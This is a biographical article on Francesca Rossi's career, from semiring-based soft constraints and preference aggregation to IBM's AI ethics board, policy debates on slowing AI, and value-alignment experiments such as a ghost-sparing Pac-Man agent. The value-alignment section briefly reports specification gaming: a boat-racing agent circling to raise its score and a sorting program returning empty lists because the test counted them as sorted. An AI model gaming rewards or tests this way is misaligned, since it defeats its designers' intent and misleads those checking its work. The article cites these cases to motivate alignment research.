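# Francesca Rossi's career, from constraint programming to AI ethics at IBM

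## Pisa and Padova: academic posts and research on constraints and preferences

Francesca Rossi, born in Ancona in 1962, is an Italian computer scientist at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in New York. Her IBM Research staff page lists her as Global Leader for Responsible AI and AI Governance. She is also an IBM Fellow, the company's highest technical rank. Before joining IBM, she spent more than twenty years as an academic in Italy. She first studied how computers solve problems stated as constraints, and later how they can weigh preferences that cannot all be satisfied at once.

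### Degrees and posts

The fullest account of those years is Rossi's curriculum vitae of January 2016, which the Trento research foundation FBK published as *Francesca Rossi* (2016). She graduated in computer science with honours from the University of Pisa in June 1986 and was a visiting scholar at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, in 1987–88. Pisa made her an assistant professor in 1992, a year before she completed her doctorate there. Her thesis, *Constraints and Concurrency*, covered formal models that combine constraints with concurrent processes. Her adviser was Ugo Montanari. *Semiring-based soft constraints*, by Bistarelli and Rossi, lists his 1974 paper among the pioneering works of the constraint field. She moved to the University of Padova as an associate professor in 1998 and became a tenured full professor there in 2001.

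Sources disagree about when Rossi's post at Padova ended. Some short biographies say 2018, although she joined IBM in October 2015. Her curriculum vitae explains most of the gap, since it describes her as "on leave" from Padova while at IBM and still lists the chair as current. IBM's *Francesca Rossi*, a newsroom profile, also mentions a leave of absence, but dates it from her stay at Harvard a year earlier, which she calls a sabbatical. The profile's "22-year academic career" fits the span from 1992 to 2014. IBM Research says she was a professor in Padova for 20 years before she joined the company. That cannot be right as stated, because she was still in Pisa in 1995; the figure works only from 1998 to 2018, with the leave included. Most likely she stopped working in Padova by 2015 and gave up the chair in 2018.

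### Constraints, hard and soft

*Constraint Programming* (Rossi, van Beek and Walsh, 2006) defines a constraint satisfaction problem as a set of variables, a domain of possible values for each, and relations that must hold among them. In a university timetable, for example, the variables are the room and hour of each course, and one of the relations is that no teacher can be in two classes at the same time. The user states the relations, and a general-purpose solver looks for values that satisfy them all. The solver combines search, which tries values and backs up when they fail, with filtering, which uses the constraints to rule out values before the search reaches them.

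People also put wishes into such problems. *Preferences in constraint satisfaction and optimization* (Rossi, Venable and Walsh, 2008) gives the example of a teacher who would rather not teach on Fridays. Entering every such wish as a strict rule may make a timetable impossible, but leaving the wishes out gives the solver no basis for choosing a good timetable over a bad one. In the early 1990s, several groups therefore devised soft constraints, which can be met to a degree or broken for a penalty. But each kind had its own theory and algorithms, and a result proved for one kind could not be assumed to hold for another.

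Rossi, Montanari and Stefano Bistarelli, all then in Pisa, proposed a common framework. A first version was Bistarelli, Montanari and Rossi (1995), in *Constraint Solving over Semirings*; the full one was Bistarelli, Montanari and Rossi (1997), in *Semiring-based Constraint Satisfaction and Optimization*, for which Scopus counts 559 citations. Their observation was that all these schemes need only a set of levels and two operations on it. The structure they used, a *c-semiring*, has the form (A, +, ×, 0, 1):

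- A is the set of levels, with 0 the worst and 1 the best. The levels are often numbers but need not be.
- × combines levels. A solution that gets level a from one constraint and level b from another gets a × b from the two together.
- \+ compares levels. Level b is at least as good as level a exactly when a + b = b.

Here + and × stand for operations that each user chooses to suit the problem, as long as they obey certain laws. Order and grouping make no difference to either operation, × distributes over +, a + a = a, a + 1 = 1, and a × 0 = 0. It follows that a × b is never better than a, so an extra constraint either leaves a solution as good as it was or makes it worse.

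A soft constraint is then a function that assigns a level to every combination of values of its variables. To score a complete solution, the solver combines with × the levels that all the constraints give it. To find the best score, it compares the solutions with +. Bistarelli, Montanari and colleagues (1999), in *Semiring-Based CSPs and Valued CSPs*, show how the older schemes drop out as special cases:

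| Scheme | Levels | Combining (×) | Comparing (+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0 and 1 | logical "and" | logical "or" |
| Fuzzy | from 0 to 1 | the lower value | the higher value |
| Probabilistic | from 0 to 1 | ordinary product | the higher value |
| Weighted | costs, written as negative numbers | ordinary sum | the higher value, so the lower cost |

In the classical row, a solution scores 1 only if every constraint gives it 1, so it must satisfy them all. Anyone who invents a new scheme can tell which theorems hold for it by checking which laws its operations obey.

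### What the choice of rule decides

Food and wine are the stock example in Rossi's papers on preferences. A diner might rate fish 0.6 and meat 0.9, white wine 0.8 and red wine 0.7. The diner also rates the pairings: fish with white 1, fish with red 0.3, meat with white 0.4, and meat with red 0.7. The fuzzy rule scores a meal by its lowest value. The weighted rule adds up the meal's costs, with each cost here set to 10 times (1 minus the preference).

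| Meal | Main | Wine | Pairing | Lowest value | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, white | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 |
| Fish, red | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4 + 3 + 7 = 14 |
| Meat, white | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 |
| Meat, red | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **0.7** | 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 |

Under the fuzzy rule, meat with red wine is the better meal, scoring 0.7 against 0.6 for fish with white. Under the weighted rule, fish with white is better because it has the lower score, 6 against 7. A classical solver would first need a cut-off. If the diner forbids everything below 0.5, both meals pass and the solver has no basis for choosing between them. If the cut-off is 0.75, no meal passes.

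The diner's tastes stay the same throughout, but the rule determines whether a strong point can make up for a weak one. The weighted rule allows this, while under the fuzzy rule a perfect match between fish and white wine cannot offset a lukewarm view of fish. Bistarelli and colleagues connect this difference to an old division in the theory of social welfare between egalitarians, who want the worst-off person to do as well as possible, and utilitarians, who want the largest sum. The parallel is exact if the three columns of the menu are treated as the views of three guests.

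Neither rule is right in general. In 2008 Rossi and colleagues recommended the fuzzy one for critical uses such as medicine and aerospace, where one bad failure matters most. They also noted its known fault, the "drowning effect", in which two meals with the same lowest score count as equal however much they differ otherwise. The weighted rule avoids this but depends more on the exact numbers. If the diner's penalty grew with the square of each shortfall, meat with red would win again, by 19 to 20. Whoever states the problem chooses the rule. The framework also allows mixtures, such as one in the 1999 paper that compares the lowest values first and uses sums only to break ties.

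The levels also need not form a single ranking. Someone running a computer network may want both a low total computing time and plenty of work for the least-used machine. Combining the c-semirings for these two aims gives a new c-semiring whose levels are pairs, some of which cannot be compared. Thomas Schiex, Hélène Fargier and Gérard Verfaillie published a rival framework of "valued" constraints in the same year, 1995. Their framework required a complete ranking, which made it less general but allowed stronger algorithms.

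### Adding costs, and why filtering failed

That difference mattered because the Pisa framework had a weakness in cases that many applications need. Finding the best solution is NP-hard, so in practice the time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and solvers depend on filtering to reduce the search. In the 1999 paper, Bistarelli and colleagues prove that filtering leaves the problem equivalent to the original if × is idempotent, meaning that combining a level with itself changes nothing. Fuzzy constraints meet this condition, since the lower of 0.7 and 0.7 is still 0.7, but weighted constraints do not, since 3 plus 3 is 6.

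In the menu example, white wine has level 0.8 by itself, but no meal with white wine scores above 0.6. A fuzzy solver can lower white wine to 0.6 without changing any meal's score, and a second pass changes nothing. The same procedure fails on costs. The cheapest meal with white wine costs 6, so the solver adds 6 to the wine's own cost of 2 and gets 8. Fish with white wine now appears to cost 12. The next pass raises the wine's cost to 20, and the one after that to 44. The cost keeps growing because each pass adds costs that the solver has already counted.

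According to *Semiring-Based and Valued CSPs Revisited*, a 2026 retrospective by Schiex, Rossi, Bistarelli and Fargier, Schiex found a working fix in 2000. The solver should move costs instead of copying them, removing from one place whatever it adds in another. This requires an operation that undoes ×, as subtraction undoes addition.

In the menu example, either wine costs at least 2, so the solver subtracts 2 from both and puts it in a common account included in every meal's total. Pairing meat with either wine costs at least 3, so the solver subtracts 3 from both meat pairings and adds it to the cost of meat, which rises from 1 to 4. Fish also costs 4, so the solver moves 4 from both mains to the common account, bringing it to 6. The totals for all four meals are unchanged. No meal can cost less than 6, and fish with white wine costs exactly 6, so the solver can choose it without trying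 the alternatives.

Real problems are rarely that simple, but even a partial bound of this kind lets a solver skip whole branches of a search. The technique went into toulbar2, an open-source solver that has won international competitions and that researchers have used to design new proteins. For semiring-based constraints, Bistarelli and Gadducci added a form of division in *Enhancing constraints manipulation in semiring-based formalisms* that also works when the levels have no complete ranking.

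The rival camp and its successors did most of the repair, and Rossi's part in it was small. According to the retrospective, researchers on probabilistic models had already seen by 1991 that semiring operations suffice for one of the main exact solution methods, and a group in Kiev had published closely related cost-moving algorithms in Russian in the 1970s. On this evidence, the Pisa paper contributed a common language for soft constraints and a clear statement of which algorithms were safe for which kind.

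### From one agent to many

By the mid-2000s the field was large enough to justify an encyclopedia, and Rossi, van Beek and Walsh (2006) edited one, the *Handbook of Constraint Programming*. They explain in the introduction that earlier books had to keep to the main notions and techniques, and that they wanted to cover the whole field. The handbook runs to 978 pages, with a foreword by Montanari and 26 self-contained survey chapters by specialists. The first part covers the foundations: the history of the field from 1965 to 1985, filtering, the main search methods, which classes of problem are easy, and modelling. Rossi wrote the chapter on soft constraints with Pedro Meseguer and Schiex. The second part covers programming languages, extensions such as problems that change while they are being solved, and applications from vehicle routing to bioinformatics. Rossi was president of the Association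 for Constraint Programming at the time.

Her own work was already moving towards preferences as a subject in their own right, partly because soft constraints express only some of them. Combining scores never improves them in that framework, so it cannot represent two good things that are better together. Rossi and others later added a second scale for positive preferences. Soft constraints also cannot directly express a conditional preference that has no number attached, such as "if there is meat, I prefer red wine to white". For that, researchers use conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, which collect statements of this form and read each one as "all else being equal". As *CP-nets and Nash equilibria* points out, the wine statement ranks two meat dinners that differ only in the wine, but does not rank a meat dinner against a fish one. With soft constraints, it is easy to compare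 two given solutions but hard to find the best. With a CP-net that has no circular dependencies, finding the best outcome is quick, but comparing two given outcomes can be very hard.

In 2004, Rossi, Kristen Brent Venable and Toby Walsh extended CP-nets to groups with mCP-nets, in which several agents each have a network and vote on which of two outcomes is better. Other researchers also used the model. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) examines how much computation such votes take under majority rule and under the Pareto rule, which requires all the agents to agree.

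Her work on voting led her to social choice, the branch of economics that studies collective decisions. The field's best-known obstacle is Kenneth Arrow's proof that, with three or more options, no rule can turn people's complete rankings into a group ranking and meet three conditions. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, judge each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and make nobody a dictator. But people facing thousands of options do not have complete rankings, and if rankings can have gaps, Arrow's theorem no longer applies. A rule that ranks one option above another only when everyone does meets all three conditions, though it may leave most pairs undecided.

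Maria Silvia Pini, Rossi, Venable and Walsh showed in 2009 that this escape is narrow, because the impossibility returns once the group's ordering, even if incomplete, must have a top or a bottom. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) gives a much simpler proof of a slightly stronger result, and treats the focus on orderings with a top or bottom as somewhat arbitrary. That criticism concerns which orderings the 2009 result singles out, and the impossibility still applies to a group that needs a winner.

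*A Short Introduction to Preferences: Between Artificial Intelligence and Social Choice* (Rossi, Venable and Walsh, 2011) brought these lines together for students and researchers. It has about 70 pages of main text, compared with the Handbook's 978. It covers the modelling of preferences, uncertainty about them, and their aggregation by voting. It also covers stable marriage problems, in which the members of two groups rank each other and must be paired so that no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners.

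The chapter on uncertainty starts by noting that even a small soft constraint problem, with four variables of five values each and four constraints on two variables apiece, requires the user to supply 100 numbers. Rossi's approach was to solve problems with some of these numbers missing. A solution is *possibly optimal* if it is best under some way of filling in the missing numbers, and *necessarily optimal* if it is best under all of them. A solver can look for a necessarily optimal solution and, if there is none, prompt the user for a few more numbers and look again. In experiments that Bistarelli and Rossi report, this process ended after the user had supplied a very small percentage of the missing numbers.

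In group decisions, people may also misstate their preferences to get their way. Rossi was interested in computational complexity as a possible protection. A voting rule may be open to manipulation in principle, but finding a lie that works can take more computation than a voter can manage. She also applied matching theory outside computer science. Her 2016 FBK curriculum vitae lists her as still running a Padova project, funded with 128,000 euros for 2014 to 2016, on including patients' preferences in the protocols that decide on kidney transplants.

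## Harvard and IBM: how she came to lead the company's work on AI ethics

While the transplant project was still running, Rossi left Padova for a year as a fellow at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute for Advanced Study. She was one of fifty fellows that year from the humanities, the creative arts, the social sciences and the sciences, according to Harvard Magazine's *Radcliffe Institute for Advanced Study names 2014-2015 fellows* (2014). In IBM's newsroom profile, Rossi says her conversations there started her thinking about "ethical questions in artificial intelligence". She gave that account about five years later, in a text published by her employer, but it is consistent with a biography from the start of the Harvard year. That biography, on the MIT Club of Northern California's site, lists her interests as constraint reasoning, preferences, multi-agent systems, computational social choice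 and AI, and does not include ethics.

### Posts and titles

Rossi went straight from Harvard to IBM in October 2015, but she probably became its AI ethics global leader later. Her curriculum vitae of January 2016 gives her post as "research scientist", and she would hardly have left out the leadership title if she already held it. Baram (2021), in the Fortune article *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics*, says she joined the company in that role. IBM (2024), in a review of its ethics board's first five years, also dates the appointment of an AI Ethics Global Leader to 2015. Both probably give the year she joined IBM as the year she took the title. A date of 2017 for the title would fit the documents, and she certainly held it by January 2019, when ACM (2019), the main American society for computing, interviewed her about its duties.

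IBM made her a Fellow in 2020. Its newsroom profile of her, one of a series on IBM Fellows, is undated, but it mentions that she had recently chaired the AAAI conference, which she did in 2020.

Her title changed to the present one, Global Leader for Responsible AI and AI Governance, after November 2024, when IBM still used the old one, and by the end of 2025, when her World Economic Forum profile had the new title in its text and the old one in its heading. The International Journalism Festival still used the old title in March 2026, and IBM Research's staff page has the new one at the top and the old one in the biography below.

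Rossi's duties seem to have stayed the same under the new title. In 2019 she told ACM that she led research on value alignment and coordinated the work on AI ethics across IBM's divisions. In October 2023 she gave a committee of the Italian Chamber of Deputies a longer list in *Come supportare un approccio responsabile all'Intelligenza Artificiale* (Rossi, 2023): staff education, guidelines for developers, risk assessment, internal governance through the ethics board, and partnerships with universities and other companies. According to her World Economic Forum profile, which uses the new title, she leads research projects and co-chairs the board. IBM has also renamed the AI Ethics Board the Responsible Technology Board, according to the company's later article on the anniversary. The new wording may suit Rossi, who told Baram in 2021 that she did not like the phrase "ethical AI" because technology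 is neither ethical nor unethical in itself and what matters is the people and institutions around it.

### How the board works

Baram reports that Rossi began by gathering 40 colleagues and eventually set up the board. Its powers grew. The original plan was for a body to "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)" the development of AI by IBM and its clients, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of a case study of IBM by the World Economic Forum and Santa Clara University. The board received its formal mandate in 2019, and Rossi has chaired it since then with Christina Montgomery, the company's chief privacy officer.

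In IBM's *A look into IBM's AI ethics governance framework*, Rossi and Montgomery describe a structure with four levels. At the top, a Policy Advisory Committee of senior executives oversees the board and helps set how much risk the company will accept. Below the board, each business unit has "focal points", employees trained in AI ethics who are the first to hear of a concern. The fourth level is a looser network of volunteers who promote the principles among their colleagues. A project office under the chief privacy officer connects the levels and helps draw up the board's agendas.

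In a hypothetical case, a consulting team wants to build a system that ranks job applicants for a client. The unit's focal point would look at the system's data, who would use it and where, and whether it could also be used harmfully, such as to choose whom to dismiss. According to an IBM article on the risk assessment, focal points handle low-risk cases themselves, while higher-risk cases get a formal assessment and go to the board. In IBM's descriptions, the outcome is usually a set of guardrails, meaning conditions on how the team may build or use the system.

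Rossi told Carnegie Council's *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022) that the board makes all of the company's decisions about AI ethics, including its internal policies and processes. Its members are the top people in their divisions, from research and products to marketing and legal, so they can carry out its decisions there. This gives the board more power than an advisory panel would have, but it also means that the people who judge a risky product may include the executive who wants to sell it. All the members named in IBM's 2024 review work for the company, including its chief sustainability officer and the general manager for data and AI software products.

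The board's best-documented result is a list of risks. The board published a white paper on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers use to build more specific ones. IBM turned the paper into its AI Risk Atlas, which covers more than 60 risks, and then into a questionnaire inside watsonx.governance, a product it sells to other companies. The board also supports the ethics training that every IBM employee must take each year.

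Individual rulings are much harder to find. In June 2020 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the US Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. One would expect an ethics board to have shaped this decision, but IBM's 2024 review does not mention it, and so gives no grounds for crediting the board. Nor does the review name any project that the board refused or changed, or say how many cases reached it. IBM (2023) states that the results of the reviews are open to all employees. Outsiders can check that the procedure exists, but not how often it stops anything, so they cannot verify Rossi's description of the board as "proactive and agile" in IBM's *Balancing innovation and trust*.

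### Policy work outside IBM

In 2016 IBM helped found the Partnership on AI, which brings companies, universities and civil-society groups together to agree on good practice. Rossi led the company's part in founding it and, according to Partnership on AI's *Professor Francesca Rossi*, represented the company on its board of directors. The Partnership publishes voluntary guidance for its members, such as its 2023 practices for labelling AI-generated video and audio.

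The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had more effect on law. Its 52 members, Rossi among them, published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines set seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
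- accountability

The five "pillars" of IBM's own framework are privacy, fairness, explainability, robustness and transparency. The European list goes further on human control, accountability and effects on society, and Rossi told Baram that all three were important additions to IBM's five. The guidelines were voluntary, but the preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 cites the seven requirements. Because the guidelines had 52 authors, it is impossible to tell which parts were Rossi's.

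Sources differ on her role at the Global Partnership on AI, which governments set up in 2020 to get expert advice. She told the Italian deputies in 2023 that she was on its steering committee. IBM Research lists her as co-chair of the partnership's working group on responsible AI, while her World Economic Forum profile calls the group "Responsible AI Investment". The partnership produced reports and pilot projects for its member governments, and in 2024 it merged its work with that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies.

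Rossi co-chairs the OECD's expert group on AI futures. The group's main product is a 2024 report, *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives*, which identifies ten priority risks, ten priority benefits and ten policy priorities. One of the risks is a race between developers who spend too little on safety.

Rossi is also on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute is best known for an open letter of March 2023 that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Rossi has since opposed such a pause, as her advisory role does not commit her to supporting the institute's campaigns.

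### Her position in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI companies had taken up campaigners' idea of slowing AI down. Il Post's *Cosa vuol dire rallentare le AI* (2026) called it the industry's most widely shared proposal for reducing safety risks. Two Italian outlets asked Rossi about the debate.

In *Chi saprà costruire fiducia vincerà la sfida dell'IA*, an interview of 7 October, Covato (2026) asked Rossi which present risks people underrate. She began with discrimination, saying that systems that learn from data can repeat and amplify existing inequalities in hiring, credit and health care, often in ways that are hard to detect. On information, she was less worried about any particular falsehood than about people losing confidence that they can establish what is true. She thought the most underrated risk might be uncritical reliance on machines, which over time can weaken people's ability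 to judge, learn and decide. She added that public debate focuses on how many jobs AI will change and much less on how to retrain people and redesign their work.

She also denied that safety and competitiveness are opposing forces to be balanced. In her view, the advantage in the coming years will go to whoever builds systems that people can trust, and having the most powerful models will not be enough.

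On 26 November she spoke at an event held by the news agency Adnkronos. Pulcini (2026), in *Rossi (Ibm): "Rallentare lo sviluppo dell'Ai è impossibile"*, quotes her as saying that it is impossible to stop or slow a global process. Zazoom's repost of the agency's story, *Rossi Ibm* (2026), includes some of her reasoning. She said that some people may agree to a slowdown and others will not, and that talk of slowing new capabilities treats them as separate from the technology's governance, when the two should develop together.

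She had already expressed this view in 2023, when she told the Italian deputies that consulting everyone AI affects is a faster way to the real goal, human progress, even though it may seem to slow technology down. In February 2024 she was on the programme of the World AI Cannes Festival for a debate on whether to slow AI research.

The proposals on the other side are more limited than the word "slowing" suggests. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he asked for laws that would require risk assessments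 and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Rossi's claim of impossibility is strong against a halt that every country would have to join, but weaker against Amodei's plan, because a national law can bind a country's own companies whatever other countries do. A delay of two or three months would matter little if the leading companies are further ahead than that, and a good deal if they are not. President Trump has argued that holding AI back would favour China. The July letter is even harder for Rossi to dismiss, because its signatories ask for the tools that would make a slowdown workable and could accept that those tools do not yet exist.

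Her own alternative also needs agreement between rivals. Puliafito (2026), in *Tutti i rinvii di un governo globale delle ia*, traces ten years of proposals for common international rules, beginning with one that Japan's communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, made to the G7 countries in April 2016. He says the political and economic interests of the moment defeated them every time. In the October interview, Rossi suggests starting with technical standards, testing methods and shared safety practices. These have often crossed political divides because they meet practical needs, and no country wants AI that escapes control or carries out large-scale cyberattacks. This is plausible, but a shared test is of limited use without a rule for models that fail it, and requiring those models to wait would be a slowdown.

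For the same reason, her charge that slowing separates capabilities from governance does not fit Amodei's plan, which consists mostly of governance. The dispute is about speed. Rossi told the Italian deputies that the technology moves very fast compared with legislation. Those who want to slow down conclude that the technology should wait for the rules, while she concludes that companies must fill the gap with their own training, risk assessments and internal controls. The public would then have to trust controls whose results it cannot see, as with IBM's board.

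They also disagree about what to regulate. Rossi wants rules based on the risk of each application. Her example is bias, which developers cannot properly find or correct in a general model because it depends on what someone later uses the model for. IBM takes the same position and opposes licences for AI. This approach suits the present risks that she listed in October, which come largely from systems already in use, so delaying the next model would do little to reduce them. It is much less suited to the dangers that she expects all countries to fear. A model that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks is dangerous before anyone has built an application on it, and rules about applications will not help if someone steals it.

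Both sides have a commercial interest, so that interest doesn't show who is right. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies already in the lead. IBM sells governance software and gains if customers see governance as the answer.

Her claim that safety and competitiveness do not conflict holds best in IBM's market. She told Baram that a company should avoid anything that would damage its clients' trust, even if it is legal. Business clients can often notice a bad product and switch to another supplier. That pressure is weaker when the harm falls on people who are not customers, or when the first company to release a model wins the market before its faults are discovered. Her OECD group had such a race in mind when it listed underinvestment in safety as a risk.

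## Research at IBM on AI that follows human values

Besides co-chairing the ethics board, Rossi researches value alignment at IBM, the problem of making AI systems follow human values and norms. In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) describe it as the idea that an agent may pursue only goals that fit human values. They cite systems that broke none of their written rules but failed to do what their designers intended. A program in a boat-racing game went in circles hitting the same targets because this raised its score. A sorting program always returned an empty list because the test counted an empty list as sorted. Rossi and Mattei want designers to let a system choose how to reach a goal, but only within limits based on ethical principles. They call such a system "ethically bounded".

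### Ethics as a kind of constraint

Rossi began working on AI that follows human values shortly before she joined IBM. In the first half of 2015, during her year at Harvard, the Future of Life Institute invited proposals for research on safe AI. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Elon Musk funded the programme, and the first round gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers. The institute's grant record, *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*, lists Rossi as primary investigator, with Padova as her affiliation and a recommended grant of $275,000. The timing supports her account that her interest in ethics began at Harvard, where Joshua Greene, one of her partners in the project, was a professor.

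The plan reused Rossi's existing tools, soft constraints and CP-nets, to express a few basic ethical "laws" and further rules whose priority could depend on the context. When outcomes were uncertain, the system would limit the risk of breaking a law. In group decisions, it would replace ordinary preference aggregation with a "fusion" of preferences, values and constraints. For example, if four of five passengers in a self-driving car wanted to break the speed limit, a vote would let them, but a fusion would first check their wish against the law.

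The first results were mostly ideas. *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) set out the programme and won a prize for visionary papers at that year's AAAI conference. *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi* (Kumar, 2016) lists two papers, a workshop and a university course among the project's products, but no experiment. Two years later, Rossi and Mattei still considered it an open question how to turn the 2016 approach into working procedures for teams of people and machines.

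Research on single agents progressed further. Ethical principles, like preferences, rank possible decisions from better to worse, so Rossi and her colleagues reasoned that the same formalism could express both. In a method she developed with Andrea Loreggia, Mattei and Venable, one CP-net represents a person's preferences, another represents the ethical priorities, and the system estimates the distance between them. If the distance is small enough, the system follows the person's preferences. Otherwise, it goes through the person's options in order of preference until it finds an acceptable compromise. For example, a diner whose doctor has advised against red meat might get a second or third choice.

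The first test compares whole rankings, so someone whose preferences match the ethical ones almost everywhere, but who badly wants one seriously harmful thing, could pass it and get that thing. The method also requires someone to write down the ethical ranking, so Rossi's group also tried learning the limits from examples. In one system, a parent marks films as suitable or unsuitable for a child, and the recommender learns to stay within those limits even when another film would probably get a higher rating.

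### Teaching Pac-Man not to eat ghosts

The group's best-known experiment extended learning from examples to long sequences of decisions. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues first described it in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018). Rossi was also an author of the 2019 journal version, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*.

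In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Two capsules briefly make the ghosts "scared", and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The researchers decided that eating ghosts was wrong, and the agent had to infer this rule from 100 demonstrations.

The first of the system's three parts used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain a given behaviour. The table compares the game's own rewards with the inferred ones, rescaled here to the same overall size.

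| Event | Reward in the game | Reward inferred from the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | about +3 |
| Winning | +500 | about +53 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | about −930 |
| Losing | −500 | about −225 |

The method correctly inferred that the demonstrators would rather lose than eat a ghost. An agent trained on the inferred rewards ate 0.03 ghosts per game and scored 1,269 points on average, out of a possible 1,370 without eating ghosts. The second part, an agent trained on the ordinary game rewards, averaged 1,676 points out of a possible 2,170.

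The third part, the "orchestrator", chooses which of the two agents makes the move at each step. Its only input is the distance to the nearest scared ghost. It learns from a blend of the two kinds of reward, including each agent's expected future rewards. The user sets the weight of the demonstrators' rewards, λ, between 0 and 1, and the game's rewards get a weight of 1 − λ.

Noothigattu and colleagues expected a gradual trade-off, but Pac-Man's behaviour changed abruptly. It ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or less and almost none when λ was above 0.22. The inferred rewards explain most of this. Eating a ghost adds 200 × (1 − λ) to the total reward and subtracts 930 × λ, and these amounts are equal when λ is about 0.18. Later rewards probably account for the difference between 0.18 and the observed threshold. Because the amounts are the same for every ghost, the behaviour changes for all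 of them at once.

At moderate values of λ, the orchestrator let the score-maximizing agent play until Pac-Man ate a capsule, switched to the ghost-sparing agent until the ghosts recovered, and then switched back. The researchers combined two trained agents, rather than training one on the sum of the rewards, so that an observer could see which agent was in control at each step.

The researchers gave the agent a lot of help. The demonstrations came from a program they had trained with a penalty of 1,000 points for each ghost eaten, and the program made a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error. They also told the learner which four events to consider, including eating ghosts, so it only had to learn how good or bad each one was. Noothigattu and colleagues left learning without such hand-picked features to future work, along with handling demonstrators who disagree about what good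 behaviour is.

The limit is also less firm than the word "bounded" suggests. By the same arithmetic, at λ = 0.4 the agent would start eating ghosts again if each were worth more than about 620 points. In the terms of Rossi's earlier work, the limit is a weighted constraint rather than a hard one, so a large enough gain can outweigh it.

Other researchers have returned to the example. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) replaced the demonstrations with explicit norms of "benevolence" and produced the same ghost-sparing play, so a rule this simple does not have to be learned from examples. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) questions whether the ghost-sparing policy should be called "ethical". The inferred rewards support that doubt because they also favor collecting dots and winning, so they describe a competent player who avoids ghosts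 and do not separate ethics from the aim of winning.

### Fast and slow solvers

From 2020, Rossi and her colleagues developed a more general way to choose between methods. They based it on *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who discussed the work with them. Kahneman distinguishes System 1, which is quick and intuitive, from System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Their design, SOFAI (short for "slow and fast AI"), has fast solvers that answer from past experience and slow solvers that reason about the problem. A metacognitive module, which monitors the system's own thinking, decides whether to trust the fast answer.

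A fast solver always goes first. The module gives its answer a trust score, limited by both the solver's confidence and its past record of respecting the constraints. If the score exceeds a set caution threshold and the task is going about as well as usual, the module accepts the answer. Otherwise, it checks whether there is time to run the slow solver and whether the likely improvement is large enough to justify using it. Between tasks, the module re-solves some old problems with the slow solver alone and adjusts its later choices if this would have produced better results.

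The 2025 article *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, by Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, connects this design to value alignment. A person who wants a large piece of cake can stop and remember that so much sugar is unhealthy. In the same way, the module could overrule a fast solver whose habits do not yet reflect the right values.

The group tested the design on finding a route through a grid. The system loses 4 points for each move and 50 for breaking a constraint, by entering a forbidden square or making a forbidden kind of move, and it earns 10 for reaching the goal. Each move has a one in ten chance of going astray. In the first version, Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues ran 1,000 trips on each of ten grids (*Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, 2022). The system relied mostly on the slow solver at first, then used the fast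 one more often after about 450 trips because it had a store of good moves to draw on. The group compares this to a person learning to read.

The 2025 article has fuller figures, from 500 trips on each of ten grids. These are the averages for the version of the fast solver with which the combination did best:

| System | Time per trip (milliseconds) | Reward per trip | Moves per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
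| Fast solver alone | 1.3 | −453 | 12.2 |
| Slow solver alone | 236 | −208 | 11.5 |
| Combination | 70 | −122 | 9.4 |

In this test, the combination beat the slow solver on both speed and quality. The gain in speed was more consistent than the gain in quality in a further test in the same article, which had three forbidden kinds of move instead of four. The slow solver alone averaged −40 there, while five versions of the combination, each with a different fast solver, averaged between −430 and −38. Only one of the five scored higher than the slow solver, but four were faster.

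The test of caution was more informative about value alignment. When the researchers raised the caution setting from lowest to highest, the system used the slow solver for 34% of moves instead of 22%, and the number of broken constraints fell from 1.75 to 0.94 per trip. The most cautious system still broke about one rule per trip, partly because of random slips and partly because it treats a broken rule as a penalty to weigh against other penalties, as the Pac-Man agent did.

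### From small games to language models

Only a few things are forbidden in the grid, and only one is forbidden in Pac-Man. Language models take on almost any task that people can put into words, so methods that work in small games may not carry over to them. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) argue that full alignment is unattainable because nobody can list all the uses and outputs of a general-purpose model. They also criticize research on value alignment for rarely trying to define values. The Pac-Man experiment is open to both criticisms, since its researchers chose the value themselves and listed every event that could matter.

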